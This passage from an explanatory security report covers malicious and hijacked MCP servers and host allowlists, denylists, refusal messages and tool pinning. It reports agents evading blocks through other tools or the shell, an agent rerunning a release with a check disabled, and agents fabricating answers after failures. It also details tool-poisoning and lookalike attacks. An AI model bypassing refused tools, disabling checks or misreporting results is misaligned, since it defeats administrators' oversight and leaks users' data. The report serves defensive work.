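To attract users, the operators manipulated GitHub's search results. Apiiro tried 54 searches that a developer might make, and one of the operation's repositories came first in 18. Of 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or posted on the repositories, 1,222 appeared to come from a mass-created batch, and a bot had made nearly all of the code updates. As with the Oura copy, the attackers had created the signs of popularity and activity that a developer might use to judge the project.

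### A genuine server hijacked for 35 minutes

Attackers can also take over a real project instead of imitating one. In September 2026, an attacker gained control of the maintainer account for a legitimate npm package, `@dforge-core/dforge-mcp`. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* describes how the security company CloudSEK reconstructed the attack.

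The attacker's first release broke the package's installation. A second release worked and remained the newest version for about 35 minutes. It contained a hidden line of code that let the attacker control the machine remotely when a host started the server. Downloading the release without starting the server did not run the malicious code.

The release also had a valid signed record of its origin because the attacker had used the project's own automated release process. CloudSEK writes that such a record shows where something was built, "not whether its source was honest".

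CloudSEK found no evidence that the attacker had compromised any organisation through the package, so this is a confirmed attack on a real project with no confirmed theft from its users. Following the advice to install only genuine servers would not have protected anyone who updated during those 35 minutes, because they would have received the attacker's code.

### What the surveys count

The recorded cases depend on what security companies happened to find, so several companies have also surveyed registries in bulk. The survey figures are much larger than the number of confirmed attacks, partly because they measure opportunities for attack.

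UpGuard took 43 brand keywords, such as GitHub and Tableau, from verified servers and searched for them among unverified ones. It found 3 to 15 unverified lookalikes for each official brand server. These lookalikes made up 10% to 16% of all servers in the registries it studied. In one search for HubSpot, a customer-management service, it found nine remote servers. All nine were in use, but HubSpot ran only one of them.

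UpGuard's survey counts any unverified server that uses a brand's name as a "lookalike". UpGuard acknowledged that developers naturally want to share tools for products they use, but it did not report examining the servers' code, so a volunteer's honest HubSpot connector counts the same as a fake that steals data. UpGuard calls the ecosystem "susceptible" because users make typing errors and registries accept servers with similar names. The survey doesn't show that attackers have exploited either.

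In *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), published by The Hacker News, OX Security says it looked at 15,465 servers from five registries and reduced them to 5,095 distinct web hosts. About 2.3% of the host names no longer led anywhere. Six were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. A buyer would inherit the old server's address and receive requests from any agent still configured to use it. OX described this as a possibility and did not report any cases.

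OX's larger survey covered 542,207 software components between July and October 2026. They included npm and PyPI packages, MCP servers and agent skills, and the company tracked the suspicious ones. Infosecurity Magazine reported the main results in November:

- 82% of the MCP servers were malicious in the first version that OX observed.
- 67% ran on computers controlled by the publisher, so outsiders could not check the code in use.
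- OX could trace the owner of the source code for 70% of the servers, against 93% of npm packages.

The 82% can apply only to servers that OX had flagged as suspicious. It is less clear whether the other two percentages also apply only to those servers. Infosecurity Magazine doesn't report how OX decided which servers to flag or how many it flagged, so the survey doesn't show how likely a randomly chosen MCP server is to be malicious.

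It is also unclear what made most of the flagged servers suspicious. Prompt injection or tool poisoning appeared in 22% of them and code that ran during installation or loading in 16%, so at least 62% had neither. Some of the instructions counted as prompt injection or tool poisoning may be innocent, since honest publishers write instructions too.

If OX's classification is sound, the 82% figure means that a check comparing each new version with an earlier clean one would miss most malicious servers, because OX never saw a clean version of them. For those servers, deciding whether to approve the first version matters more than watching for changes. But OX's first observation may not have been the first release. If OX had started watching postmark-mcp on 17 September 2025, it would have recorded the package as malicious from the start, despite its 15 earlier clean versions.

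The 67% limits what a reviewer can learn before approving a server, because a remote server's published source shows only what the publisher chose to release.

OX's percentages describe the servers, not the harm they did. A flagged server that nobody installed counts as much as one that copied thousands of emails, and victims of a silent leak may have nothing to report. The surveys, like the individual cases, therefore don't show how many users lost data.

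## How an allowlist of approved tools works

A developer looking for a mail server on GitHub or in a registry may find several imitations beside the real one, and popularity and recent activity are poor guides to which is genuine. With an allowlist, an administrator or security team chooses the approved servers in advance, and the host refuses all others, including those nobody has examined.

A denylist blocks the servers listed on it and allows all others, so it helps only after somebody has identified a harmful server. The harmful version of postmark-mcp was available for eight days before Koi published its findings, and until then few companies would have had reason to put it on a denylist. An allowlist would have blocked it from the start at any company that had not approved it.

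### The check, step by step

A host can run this check whenever a user adds a server or a session starts with one already configured:

1. Identify the server. The host reads the server's entry in its configuration, which contains a label and either a web address (for a remote server) or the command that starts the program (for a local one).
2. Compare the server with the denylist. If any entry matches, refuse the server and stop.
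3. Compare it with the allowlist. Accept the server if an entry matches or if no allowlist exists. Otherwise refuse it.
4. Connect to an accepted server and fetch its tools. Make no connection to a refused one, and return an error.

Claude Code follows this order, according to Anthropic's *Control MCP server access for your organization*. It checks a server before loading it, and again when a user reconnects it or turns it back on. A denylist match always overrides the allowlist, so an administrator can approve every server on the company's domain and still block one, such as a test server, by adding it to the denylist.

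In August 2026 GitHub introduced a similar pair of lists for Copilot, its coding assistant. According to GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings*, the Copilot app, the command-line version and the VS Code editor enforce the lists.

The third step can trip up administrators, because having no allowlist is different from having an empty one. Claude Code and Copilot treat an empty list as an order to block nearly everything, as GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings* sets out for Copilot. The coding extension Cline treats it as no restriction at all, so an administrator who emptied Cline's list to shut out local servers would let them all in. (Cline has a separate setting for blocking them.)

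| Host | No allowlist | Empty allowlist | How it recognises a local server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Loads any server that is not on the denylist | Blocks all but built-in servers and those the organisation supplies | Exact launch command, or label if the list has no command entries |
| GitHub Copilot | Loads any server that is not on the denylist | Blocks all but built-in servers | Exact launch command, or label if the list has no command entries |
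| Cline | Loads any local server | Loads any local server | Label only |

The hosts also differ in how they combine several allowlists. Suppose one list allows a mail server and a file server, and another allows the same mail server and a weather server. Claude Code merges the lists by default, so all three servers can load. Copilot requires a server to be on every list, so only the mail server can load. Merging lets users widen the company's policy by adding an allowlist to their own settings. Anthropic provides a setting that makes Claude Code ignore users' allowlists, but notes that if an administrator turns it on without supplying a list, servers that pass the denylist can still load.

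### What an entry can match

An allowlist entry can identify a server by its label, its web address or its launch command. The label is the weakest because whoever writes the configuration chooses it. A user can label any server "github", and an attacker's installation instructions can suggest that label. Anthropic therefore warns that a label entry is "not a security control", and GitHub describes such an entry as a convenience. In VS Code, the label does not verify a server's publisher, address or command, according to Microsoft's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments*.

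In September 2025, GitHub began letting companies restrict Copilot users to the servers in a private registry, but it checked local servers only by their identifiers. GitHub called this a known limitation in *Internal MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Insiders* (2025) and promised stricter matching. According to GitHub's *MCP server usage in your company*, the registry method still matches only names or identifiers, and users can get around it by editing a configuration file. GitHub now recommends the managed settings it introduced in August 2026, which can match addresses and commands.

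A web address is harder to fake, since an attacker would need control of the domain or of the server behind it. An asterisk in an entry stands for any text, so one entry can cover every path on a host or every subdomain of a company's domain. Because one address can be written in several ways, GitHub puts the entry and the server's address into a standard form before comparing them. It converts the host name to lower case, decodes disguised characters and turns letters from other alphabets into a plain code. A Cyrillic "а" therefore produces a different name from a Latin "a", even though the two look identical.

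GitHub also prevents an asterisk in the host part of an entry from matching past the slash that ends the host name. Otherwise, an entry for any subdomain of `example.com` could match a page on an attacker's site whose path contains `.example.com/`. In Claude Code, an entry that spells out a host name without a port covers only the standard port, so denying a test server this way does not block it on other ports.

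For local servers, Claude Code and Copilot check the launch command and all its arguments, in order, against the allowlist, so they refuse a command with even one extra option. But the code that the command runs can change while the command stays the same. GitHub's sample policy approves a browser-automation server by a command that requests the "latest" version of its package, so the entry covers whatever the publisher releases next.

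Claude Code's allowlist check also doesn't compare environment variables, which are settings passed to a program when it starts. Anthropic acknowledges that some of these variables change what code the program loads, and it advises administrators who want to control them to define the server themselves in a centrally managed file.

The coding agent Amp blocks local servers that set such variables. According to Amp's *MCP Registry Allowlist*, the agent also refuses options that fetch code from outside the usual package sites. It then matches the package's name and type, so approval covers every version.

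An entry could instead contain a fingerprint, a short value computed from the approved code or descriptions. If the code or descriptions change, so does the fingerprint. Claude Code and Copilot each support three kinds of entry, none of which contains a fingerprint.

### One policy and three mail servers

Suppose a company uses a remote mail server at `mail.example.com`. Its allowlist has one entry, which permits that host with any path. An employee's configuration might contain the real server or either of two fakes. The last column shows what would happen if the company approved the label "mail" instead.

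| Candidate | Label | Host in its address | Entry for the address | Entry for the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real mail server | mail | `mail.example.com` | Connects | Connects |
| Fake with the same label | mail | `tools.example.net` | Refused | Connects |
| Fake at a similar address | mail | `mail.examp1e.com` | Refused | Connects |

The last address has the digit 1 where the real one has the letter l. A person skimming a configuration file could easily miss this, but software comparing the two addresses character by character will detect the difference. The address entry would also block a fake that runs as a local program, because a list containing only addresses matches no local server.

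A careless entry can undo this protection. In Claude Code, an entry that allows any host name beginning with `mail.` would also admit a server on an attacker's own domain. Mixing kinds of entry is also risky. If the list contains the label "mail" and a launch command for some other tool, but no web addresses, Claude Code still accepts a remote server labelled "mail" from any address. Once the list contains at least one web address, Claude Code ignores labels when checking remote servers.

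The policy also depends on the reviewer entering the right address. A reviewer who approved one of the eight unofficial HubSpot servers that UpGuard found would have allowed a stranger's server and blocked HubSpot's own. Like a developer choosing from a registry, the reviewer has to work out which server is official, but does so only once for the whole company and can ask the vendor.

### Where the check runs

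A company can enforce its allowlist in the host, in a gateway between hosts and servers, or through a private registry. The host has the most information about a local server because it has the command that launches it, and it can refuse to run that command. Administrators deliver the list through managed settings that employees can't override.

An allowlist protects only the hosts that enforce it. Microsoft disables the Claude and Codex agents in VS Code by default when a company uses Copilot's managed settings, because those agents cannot enforce them. An administrator can permit the agents, but they then run without Copilot's server controls. A host that enforces the list may still exempt some servers. Claude Code does not apply the allowlist to its built-in servers, and companies use separate settings to control the connectors that Anthropic's desktop app supplies.

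A gateway relays messages between hosts and servers, so one list can cover several hosts. The gateway can check only the traffic that passes through it, and a local server that the host starts directly may bypass it. The US National Security Agency's May 2026 report *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* says that security proxies that understand MCP "remain limited and are still maturing", and advises caution in using them with sensitive data.

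A private registry is a catalogue of servers that a company has approved. It helps employees find those servers, but a separate check must block the rest. For servers that VS Code itself manages, the allowlist takes precedence, so only servers on the allowlist can run, whether or not they are in the registry. Amp uses the registry for this check, and the machine that starts a server looks it up there first.

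*MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) sorts 49 attacks by the part of the system that could stop each one earliest. It assigns tool poisoning and lookalike package names to registries and the wider supply chain. That is sensible in principle, but public registries check little about what a server does, so a company that wants this protection has to vet servers itself. The paper also compares 13 existing defences with its list of attacks and finds that most concentrate on the tools themselves, leaving gaps in hosts, network connections and the supply chain. It judges each defence by its design and does not test it.

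### Why the check must come before the descriptions

If a host lets any server connect and checks the allowlist only when the model calls a tool, the check will block calls to unapproved tools but come too late to keep hidden instructions from reaching the model.

In Invariant's email experiment, the model called only the trusted mail tool, so a check when the tool was called would have allowed the call and never examined the hostile addition server. If the host had refused the addition server before fetching its tools, the model would not have read that server's instruction.

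For local servers, the host must also run the check before starting the program, because malware like that in the fake cryptocurrency servers can act before the agent calls any tool. If an administrator has given Claude Code a fixed set of servers and someone tries to add another, Claude Code rejects the new server without contacting it. Anthropic suggests testing this with an address that has no server behind it.

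### Approving a server or a single tool

The allowlists in Claude Code and Copilot cover whole servers. An approved server may offer dozens of tools, and any it adds later are approved too. A company that wanted only the delivery statistics from the genuine Postmark server would also have to approve its email tools, unless it could remove them some other way.

An allowlist of tools is narrower. Each entry names a server and one of its tools, and the host or gateway hides the rest. This limits what a misled agent can do, which matters most with powerful servers. The NSA gives the example of GitHub's MCP server, whose tools could read and write across a user's private and public repositories. Attackers got agents to copy private content into public repositories, which an agent that could only read issues could not have done.

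The host or gateway has to remove unapproved tools from the list before the model sees it. If it only blocks calls to those tools, the model still receives their descriptions, and a hidden instruction in one of them can influence how the model uses the approved tools. Even after this filtering, an approved tool can carry a hidden instruction, and the server's general instructions may still reach the model.

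An allowlist of tools doesn't replace an allowlist of servers. If the host has already started a hostile local server, hiding its tools from the model does not stop its code from reading files. Claude Code keeps its rules for individual actions separate from its server allowlist, and Anthropic warns administrators that locking the rules does not enforce the allowlist.

### The allowlist against the five leak cases

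Allowlists work best against lookalikes. If a user tries to connect an imitation of an approved mail server, the host refuses it, as long as the allowlist identifies the approved server by its address or command and not just by a label. The two fake cryptocurrency servers would have failed this check at any company that hadn't approved them.

The check does not cover programs that a user runs outside the host. An employee who opened the fake Databricks server's launcher by hand would have infected the machine regardless of what was on the host's allowlist. Companies still need ordinary controls on which programs employees can run.

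If the host has refused an imitation tool, the agent can't choose it over the real one, however persuasive the imitation's description is. If the company had approved two mail servers and one of them was malicious, the agent could still choose that one and send it data.

An approved server's tool descriptions still reach the model, so an allowlist protects against hidden instructions in them only if the review catches them. A reviewer can check the descriptions for instructions about other tools or unrelated files. This check may miss a description that becomes harmful only when a certain phrase comes up, or a remote server that shows the reviewer clean text and sends its victims something else.

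An allowlist does not stop an approved tool from changing at the same address or under the same command. If a reviewer had approved postmark-mcp by name while it was clean, the harmful version would have run under the same entry. The genuine npm package that an attacker hijacked for 35 minutes would also have passed. Rostamzadeh and colleagues use this kind of attack to show that a check at the approval stage can assess only what a tool declares at the time. The NSA warns that a trusted server can often gain new capabilities or access to data without further approval.

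An approved address can also change hands while its allowlist entry stays the same. *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) describes how an attacker can claim a GitHub account name that a server's publisher gave up and recreate the server there. The expired domains OX Security reported pose the same risk for remote servers, since whoever buys a domain inherits any allowlist entry for it. *Securing the Integration Protocol*, from the nonprofit Center for Internet Security (CIS), describes a guide that addresses changing servers by requiring signed software and checks on its origin as well as allowlists.

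An allowlist does not protect against hostile text in an approved tool's result, because every server involved is on the list. The NSA advises treating output as untrusted even from components the organisation has vetted. A short allowlist may reduce the damage by giving a misled agent fewer tools for sending data out, but the agent can still do so with a single mail tool.

### Review effort, delay and workarounds

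Each server has to be examined before it goes on the list. Cline recommends reading the source code, evaluating permissions and data handling, checking that the project is still maintained, and trying the server in an isolated environment. It suggests that teams of 5 to 20 developers review the list every quarter and organisations of 20 to 100 review it every month. If each review covered every entry, a company with 30 approved servers and monthly reviews would do 360 checks a year.

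That is a real burden, though without an allowlist the same work falls to individual developers, who may skip it. One central review also serves everyone who uses the server. The NSA advises organisations to choose actively maintained projects, put new ones through their strictest code audit, run servers locally where possible, and list approved servers in an internal registry, which helps to limit the number they have to review. Auditing is much less useful for a remote server, since the reviewer can't see the code it runs.

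Developers may need a tool today and not get approval for it until next month. This delay was part of TeMPOraL's objection in April 2025 that locking MCP down would remove much of what made it attractive. Companies can reduce the delay by reviewing common tools before anyone asks for them. Claude Code also lets administrators supply ready-configured remote servers to everyone, and GitHub lets enterprise teams define their own lists where the central policy allows it. Team lists move the decision closer to the people who need the tool, but the people deciding may know less about security.

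Staff who find the approval process too slow may work around it. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, includes "shadow MCP servers" in its list of ten major MCP risks, which is still in beta. Developers or researchers set up these servers outside the organisation's governance, often for convenience or experiments and frequently with default passwords. A strict allowlist may reduce two other risks on the list, tool poisoning and supply-chain attacks, but increase this one if it pushes staff into using shadow servers.

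Microsoft's *MCP09*, which covers this risk on Azure, recommends preventing, finding and containing unapproved servers. For example, administrators can require every new computing resource to have tags that identify its owner and the date of its security review. The NSA suggests keeping an inventory of all agents and tools, with their versions, and regularly scanning the network for unauthorised servers. A scan may miss a server that communicates only with a host on the same laptop. The host's usage logs can help find some of these servers, and they also show administrators which tools people want approved.

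Lastly, the list needs maintenance. An honest publisher may move to a new address or change a launch command, and the old entry will block a legitimate server. If the list depends on a registry, an outage can stop work. For example, if a machine can't reach the registry, Amp blocks every server that the machine would start. Host updates can also change what a list does. Until version 2.1.259, Claude Code applied the allowlist to the servers in the administrator's own managed file, and some administrators may have used it to keep a few of them switched off. After the update, most of those servers load without notice. Microsoft advises administrators to test both an approved workflow and a harmless action that the policy should block, and to check what actually runs rather than rely on the agent's account.

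## What happens when a tool is refused

Suppose the company's mail server has moved from `mail.example.com` to `post.example.com` and nobody has updated the allowlist, so the host refuses to connect to it. An employee types "email this invoice to the client". The block keeps the invoice away from the refused server, but the agent can still try to send it another way. It has access to a newsletter server, which the company approved for its marketing team, and a tool that runs shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). Where the invoice goes depends partly on what the model and the employee are told about the block.

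### Four responses to one request

| Response | What the model sees | What the user sees | What the administrator sees | Can the invoice still leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another tool takes over | A successful result | "Invoice sent" | An ordinary call to the newsletter server | It already has |
| The mail tool vanishes | A list without a mail tool, and no reason | Perhaps a reply that the agent can't send email | A log entry, if the host writes one | Yes, if the model picks another tool |
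| The call fails with a vague error | A failure without a cause | A failure, or a finished task if the model found a way around it | Failed calls that look like an outage | Yes, and the model has reason to keep trying |
| The call fails with an explicit refusal | The tool, the rule and the next step | The same reason, and whom to ask | The refused server and the rule | Yes, if the model ignores the message and another tool can send files |

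Substitution is the worst of these because it leaks data without anyone noticing. The newsletter company now holds a client's invoice, and an employee who reads "Invoice sent" has no reason to check. If the host has no allowlist, the substitute could even be a lookalike tool.

Removing the tool without notice makes sense because the host has to keep an unapproved tool's description away from the model. But the host can remove the publisher's text and still add a short notice of its own.

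The other routes stay open after an explicit refusal, but the refusal gives the model a reason not to look for them and gives the employee a way to get the mail server approved.

### The protocol's two kinds of error

The Model Context Protocol has two ways to report a failed call. A protocol error replaces the result with a numeric code and a short message. Servers return one when a request is malformed or names an unknown tool. A tool execution error is an ordinary result with its `isError` field set to true and an explanation in the text. Servers use it for failures such as an invalid date.

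The type of error affects whether the model learns of the failure. Under the July 2026 Model Context Protocol specification, hosts "SHOULD" pass tool execution errors to the model, but only "MAY" pass on protocol errors. The guide to the official TypeScript software kit, Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, goes further and describes a protocol error as one "the model never sees". The maintainers have already reclassified input validation errors as tool execution errors for this reason. Model Context Protocol's *Input validation errors as tool execution errors* argued that models could correct a bad argument if they could read the error message.

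The specification doesn't list policy refusals under either kind. They fit best among the "business logic errors" that it treats as tool execution errors. A gateway that blocked the invoice call could return this invented example:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      {
        "type": "text",
        "text": "Company policy blocked send_email. Rule MAIL-2 does not allow this mail server. The invoice has not gone out. Do not send it with another tool. Tell the user to ask the IT help desk to approve the server."
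      }
    ],
    "isError": true
  }
}
```

The sentence about the invoice matters because a model that doesn't know whether the email went out may report that it did. The instruction not to use another tool covers the newsletter server and the shell.

If the host refuses a whole server before connecting, the model can't call the server's tools and gets no result, so the host has to write its own notice for the model and the user. The notice should not include text from the refused server. In one of Shaikh and Montaruli's 45 scenarios, the attacker's text was in the tool's name, so an error that repeated the name would have delivered the attack. The host can identify the server by the label in its own configuration, provided that it accepts only plain characters there.

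A hostile server can also fake a refusal by returning an "error" with instructions to use a different tool, much like the false error messages in Zhang and colleagues' tests. A notice that the host displays outside the conversation is harder to forge because servers can't write there.

### What Claude Code tells its users

If an administrator has deployed a fixed set of servers for Claude Code and a user tries to add another, the command fails with the error "enterprise MCP configuration is active and has exclusive control over MCP servers". The message includes the reason but no next step. According to Anthropic, servers that the user configured earlier stop loading at the next session, with no warning that policy is the cause.

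The list of configured servers is also inconsistent. According to Anthropic's general MCP guide, it shows some servers as "Blocked by enterprise managed policy" but hides those that an allowlist or denylist blocks. The same guide explains that if a user resumes a saved conversation and a server doesn't reconnect in time, a call to its tool fails with the vague error "No such tool available".

In some cloud sessions, a technical log is the only place where Claude Code records which servers it left out. Anthropic advises administrators to tell affected users which servers they are blocking. This is sensible, but if administrators do it by email, neither the model nor employees who join later will see the message.

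### What agents do after a failure or a denial

No published study appears to compare an explicit refusal of an unapproved tool with a silent one. The closest research covers broken tools, restricted computers and rules about individual tool calls.

Agents notice explicit errors much more reliably than plausible wrong results. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran six models through 24 multi-step tasks and introduced one fault in each run. When a tool returned an explicit error, the agent treated it as a problem in 91.3% of trials. When the tool returned a plausible wrong value, the agent did so in 58.8%. Agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong. Silently substituting a tool resembles the wrong-value case, because the result looks normal.

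Kraishan also told agents that a tool they needed had become unavailable. These agents reached the same end state as in one of their own fault-free runs 39.9% of the time, while two fault-free runs of the same task matched 63.3% of the time. The lower figure isn't necessarily bad for security, since an agent that stopped and explained the problem would count as a failure here. In 12.5% of these trials, agents called the same tool at least three times in a row after the fault, usually with different arguments.

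The reasoning models in the study noticed problems 9.3 points less often than their ordinary counterparts but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. If the same is true when a tool is refused, a reasoning model may be more likely to look for another way to send the invoice. The study compared only three pairs of models.

Other agents invent an answer. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that in 6% to 26% of runs with a tool fault, the agent ended by confidently fabricating an answer, and that agents recovered correctly in 19% to 68%. The fabrications happened when the agent accepted faulty data on first receiving it. Clear errors may help. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) cites work by Sethi and colleagues in which an explicit error flag removed fabrication. It also reports from its own tests with search tools that the wording of a refusal determines whether an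 agent declines to answer.

Some developers train and test agents to switch to another tool when one is unavailable, which is the opposite of what an allowlist needs. In one test in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026), a tool returns the message "This tool is unavailable now", and the agent is expected to switch to a redundant tool. This is good behaviour when a weather service is down, but in the invoice example it would send a client's data through the newsletter server.

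#### Agents on restricted computers

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, gave 12 coding agents 89 tasks on computers with and without typical company restrictions. The strictest setting limited network connections to a list, made most files read-only and removed administrator rights. The researchers did not tell the agents about the restrictions, so each one appeared as an ordinary system error, much like the vague error in the table.

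After a refusal, some agents retried, some took a different route, and some gave up. Under the strictest setting, every agent's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest fall in success rate and the largest rise in cost. Most of the additional failures were timeouts or wrong solutions, and few came from agents stopping early.

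Seven of the 89 tasks could not be solved within the policy, so agents would have been right to stop early on them. An explanation might have helped agents recognise those tasks sooner, but the study did not test one.

#### Does a reason help?

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of an explained refusal in *LEANGUARD*. Their software checks each tool call against a written policy before the call runs. They gave five Qwen models simulated customer-service tasks and compared two denial messages. One stated only that the call had not run, and the other also contained the rule and a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm an exchange.

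With the fuller denial, the number of blocked calls fell from 983 to 719. Agents met the missing requirement and completed the denied action 48 times (9.1% of denied actions), compared with 34 times (5.5%) before. Overall task success rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, which could be chance.

This is modest support for naming the rule and the next step in a denial. Most agents still did not complete the denied action, although the policy would never allow some of those actions. The test also compares two visible denials, so it offers no evidence about tools that disappear without notice. In the test, an agent could often fix its call by asking the customer a question, but asking the client will not put a mail server on the allowlist.

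*NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into automatic checks, describes an airline agent whose booking failed because of a formatting mistake. The agent tried again without telling the customer, and the check blocked the second attempt because the customer had confirmed only the first. The agent then told the customer about the block and passed the case to a human colleague with a summary that named the rule.

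Agents may also obey a notice that nothing enforces. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026), agents were asked to check the free disk space on a server. The login worked, but the login message denied access to agents. Claude Code agents stopped and reported the notice, even when their instructions claimed that the owner had authorised the check. This is encouraging for explicit refusals, but anyone who can plant such a notice may also be able to stop an agent's work.

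#### When the product itself looks for another route

In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate check reviews actions in place of the user. It blocks risky ones "while Claude looks for another route", according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The Decoder reports in *Claude Code's new auto mode tries to balance safety and speed* that after three blocks in a row or twenty in total, the program goes back to asking the user.

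Letting an agent try another route after a refusal works well when a destructive command has a harmless equivalent, because the check that refused the command also reviews its replacement. It can go wrong when the other route bypasses the safeguard. In an example from an Anthropic engineering post, an agent's software release failed a preliminary check, and the agent tried again with that check switched off. Auto mode is meant to block the second attempt.

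Shell commands are the hardest route to control, because a single shell tool can do almost anything. Sankar and colleagues' software stopped every command whose effect it could not determine, and calls to such tools made up 13% of those it stopped in a separate set of attack tests. A coding agent can't do much work under that rule. A company that allows shell commands therefore needs a separate limit on where the machine can send data, whatever its refusal messages contain.

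### When the check cannot be completed

If the policy is unreachable or contains a typing error, a host may be unable to tell whether a server is approved. It then either fails closed, which blocks the server, or fails open, which lets it through.

Software can fail open by accident. Suppose a rule forbids emailing an invoice to anyone outside the company, and the staff directory is down. When the lookup fails, a badly written program treats "outside the company" as false and sends the email. Sankar and colleagues avoid this by recording an error separately from a "false", and by allowing a call only if every relevant part of the policy was evaluated without error.

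GitHub documents that Copilot's server policies fail closed, so Copilot blocks a malformed or unverifiable configuration. Claude Code's behaviour depends on which part of the policy has failed:

- If an administrator's list of company-supplied remote servers contains an invalid entry, Claude Code drops that entry, records a notice on its status page and loads the others.
- If it has a stored copy of that list but can't confirm it with the settings server, it withholds those servers for the session and reports this on the status page.
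- If it can't read the file that restricts users to a fixed set of servers, for example because the file is in the wrong folder, users' own servers still load.

The last case fails open, probably because a file the program can't find looks the same as a company with no policy. Anthropic's instructions include a test for this, in which an administrator lists the servers on a managed machine. If any of the user's own servers appear, that is a sign that the file isn't working.

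If a system fails closed, blocking tools when it can't check the policy, an outage can stop work, as it can with Amp's registry check. Failing open, which allows the tools, is riskier against a deliberate attacker, who may be able to cause the failure and so remove the check. For a tool that sends data out of the company, blocking is the better default, and the message should make clear that the policy was unavailable. Otherwise an employee may ask for approval of a server that is already approved.

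### A refusal that happened by accident

In their study of poisoned tools, Shaikh and Montaruli measured one case of software refusing tools outright. In 14 of their 45 scenarios, the hostile server used the same tool name as the honest one. The framework Pydantic AI doesn't accept two tools with the same name, so it stopped before the model received anything and gave an error describing the conflict. This blocked 250 test cases and lowered Pydantic AI's attack success rate to 16.6%.

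The refusals account for the whole gap between Pydantic AI and the typical frameworks. Pydantic AI had 123 successful attacks in 742 scored cases. Without the 250 blocked cases, its attack success rate is 25% (123 of 492), similar to the typical frameworks. The comparison is rough, because the remaining 31 scenarios may be easier or harder than average.

The researchers' own test code merged the two servers' tool lists for five of the other frameworks, which would otherwise have failed or dropped a tool when two had the same name. In those cases the code kept the attacker's tool, which silently replaced the legitimate one. Part of Pydantic AI's advantage over those five frameworks comes from this choice in the test code.

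Shaikh and Montaruli call the protection "incidental", and the result is not a test of allowlists. Pydantic AI compared tool names with each other and had no list of approved servers. It would reject two legitimate servers that both offered a tool called `search`, and accept a malicious tool with a new name. The result does show that refusing a tool before the model reads its description works however well the model resists manipulation. But the refusal stopped the user's task as well as the attack.

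### Objections to refusing openly

Refusals interrupt work, but agents can often still finish the task. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), a policy check denied at least one call in 68 of 600 simulated airline tasks, and agents completed 52 of the 68. In retail, they completed 108 of 131 such tasks. The agents could usually correct the call or do without it, but an employee with no approved mail tool has neither option.

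A policy that is too strict also blocks harmless work. When Sankar and colleagues allowed agents only to read data in a set of attack tests, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. A refusal is useful only if somebody can carry out the next step it gives. Four of 53 candidate retail rules in *NOMOS* blocked the tools an agent needed to meet the rule's condition, and the software had to repair them.

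Frustrated users may widen the allowlist if they can edit it. Similarly, The Decoder reports that many Claude Code developers turn off all permission checks to avoid constant requests for approval. Hiding the refusal is unlikely to help, because an employee whose mail tool has vanished may look for another in a registry and install a lookalike. It is safer to send the employee to somebody who can approve the server, and to lock the list so that editing it isn't the quickest solution.

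A detailed error message could also help an attacker. The message enters the conversation, where a hostile instruction could get the model to send it to the attacker, even if the host never connects to the refused server. The attacker might then learn which mail service the company trusts, which is useful mainly if the allowlist matches labels, because labels are easy to copy. The message can therefore give only the blocked tool's name and a rule number, while the full list of approved servers stays in the administrator's log.

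## Pinning, signing and verified publisher names

A host can refuse a harmful tool only if its check detects a difference from the approved one. If an approved mail server rewrites its tool's description, the server's address and launch command stay the same. Pinning, signing and verified publisher names give the host more to compare. A pin records what a tool looked like at approval, a signature shows who wrote its definition, and a verified name links a server to an account or domain that its publisher controls.

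### Comparing a tool with its approved version

To pin a tool, the host computes a fingerprint from the tool's name, description and input format when someone approves it. The host recomputes the fingerprint whenever the server resends its tool list. If the fingerprint has changed, the host keeps the tool away from the model and returns an error.

As a simplified example, a fingerprint could be the sum of the alphabet positions of a text's letters (a is 1, z is 26), ignoring everything else. The table shows this sum for `send_email`, whose approved description is "Send an email, with optional attachments". Its publisher then adds the sentence "Images are resized."

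| Part of the tool's entry | At approval | At a later listing |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 82 | 82 |
| Description | 383 | 547 |
| Input fields (recipient, subject, body, attachment) | 330 | 330 |
| Total | 795 | 959 |

The totals differ, so the host blocks the tool. Simple addition would be too weak, because an attacker could write a hostile description that also adds up to 383. Real pinning uses a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, which makes it practically impossible to find two texts with the same fingerprint.

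A fingerprint shows that something has changed, but not whether the change is harmful. The sentence about images is harmless, yet the tool stays blocked until somebody reads the new description and approves it.

Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025), published ten days after the company's first disclosure, announced a free program that pins tools by storing a hash of each one and reporting later changes. The program runs only when the user starts it, so a description can change after one scan and affect the model before the next. It also makes its own connections to the servers, so a hostile server that could tell the scanner from the host could send each a different description. A pin inside the host avoids both problems because the host checks the same text it is about to give the model.

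Shaikh and Montaruli recommend that frameworks store a hash of each tool's description and input format when they first list the tools, then compare it at later listings. The check needs no language model and very little computing, but none of the frameworks they tested does it. Those frameworks request the tool list at most once per session, so they would have to keep the hashes between sessions to make the comparison.

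A gateway could also do the comparison for all of a company's hosts. According to Dhamsania, Microsoft's guidance for its Azure cloud recommends a registry that pins tool definitions, so that administrators can spot a rug pull when a definition changes.

### Harmful tools that pass the check

A fingerprint of a tool's entry covers the entry's text, not the tool's code. If the publisher of an approved remote mail server changes the code to copy every message to an attacker, but leaves the name, description and input format alone, the fingerprint still matches and the host accepts the tool. The harmful version of postmark-mcp would have passed the same check, since its publisher had added only one line of code.

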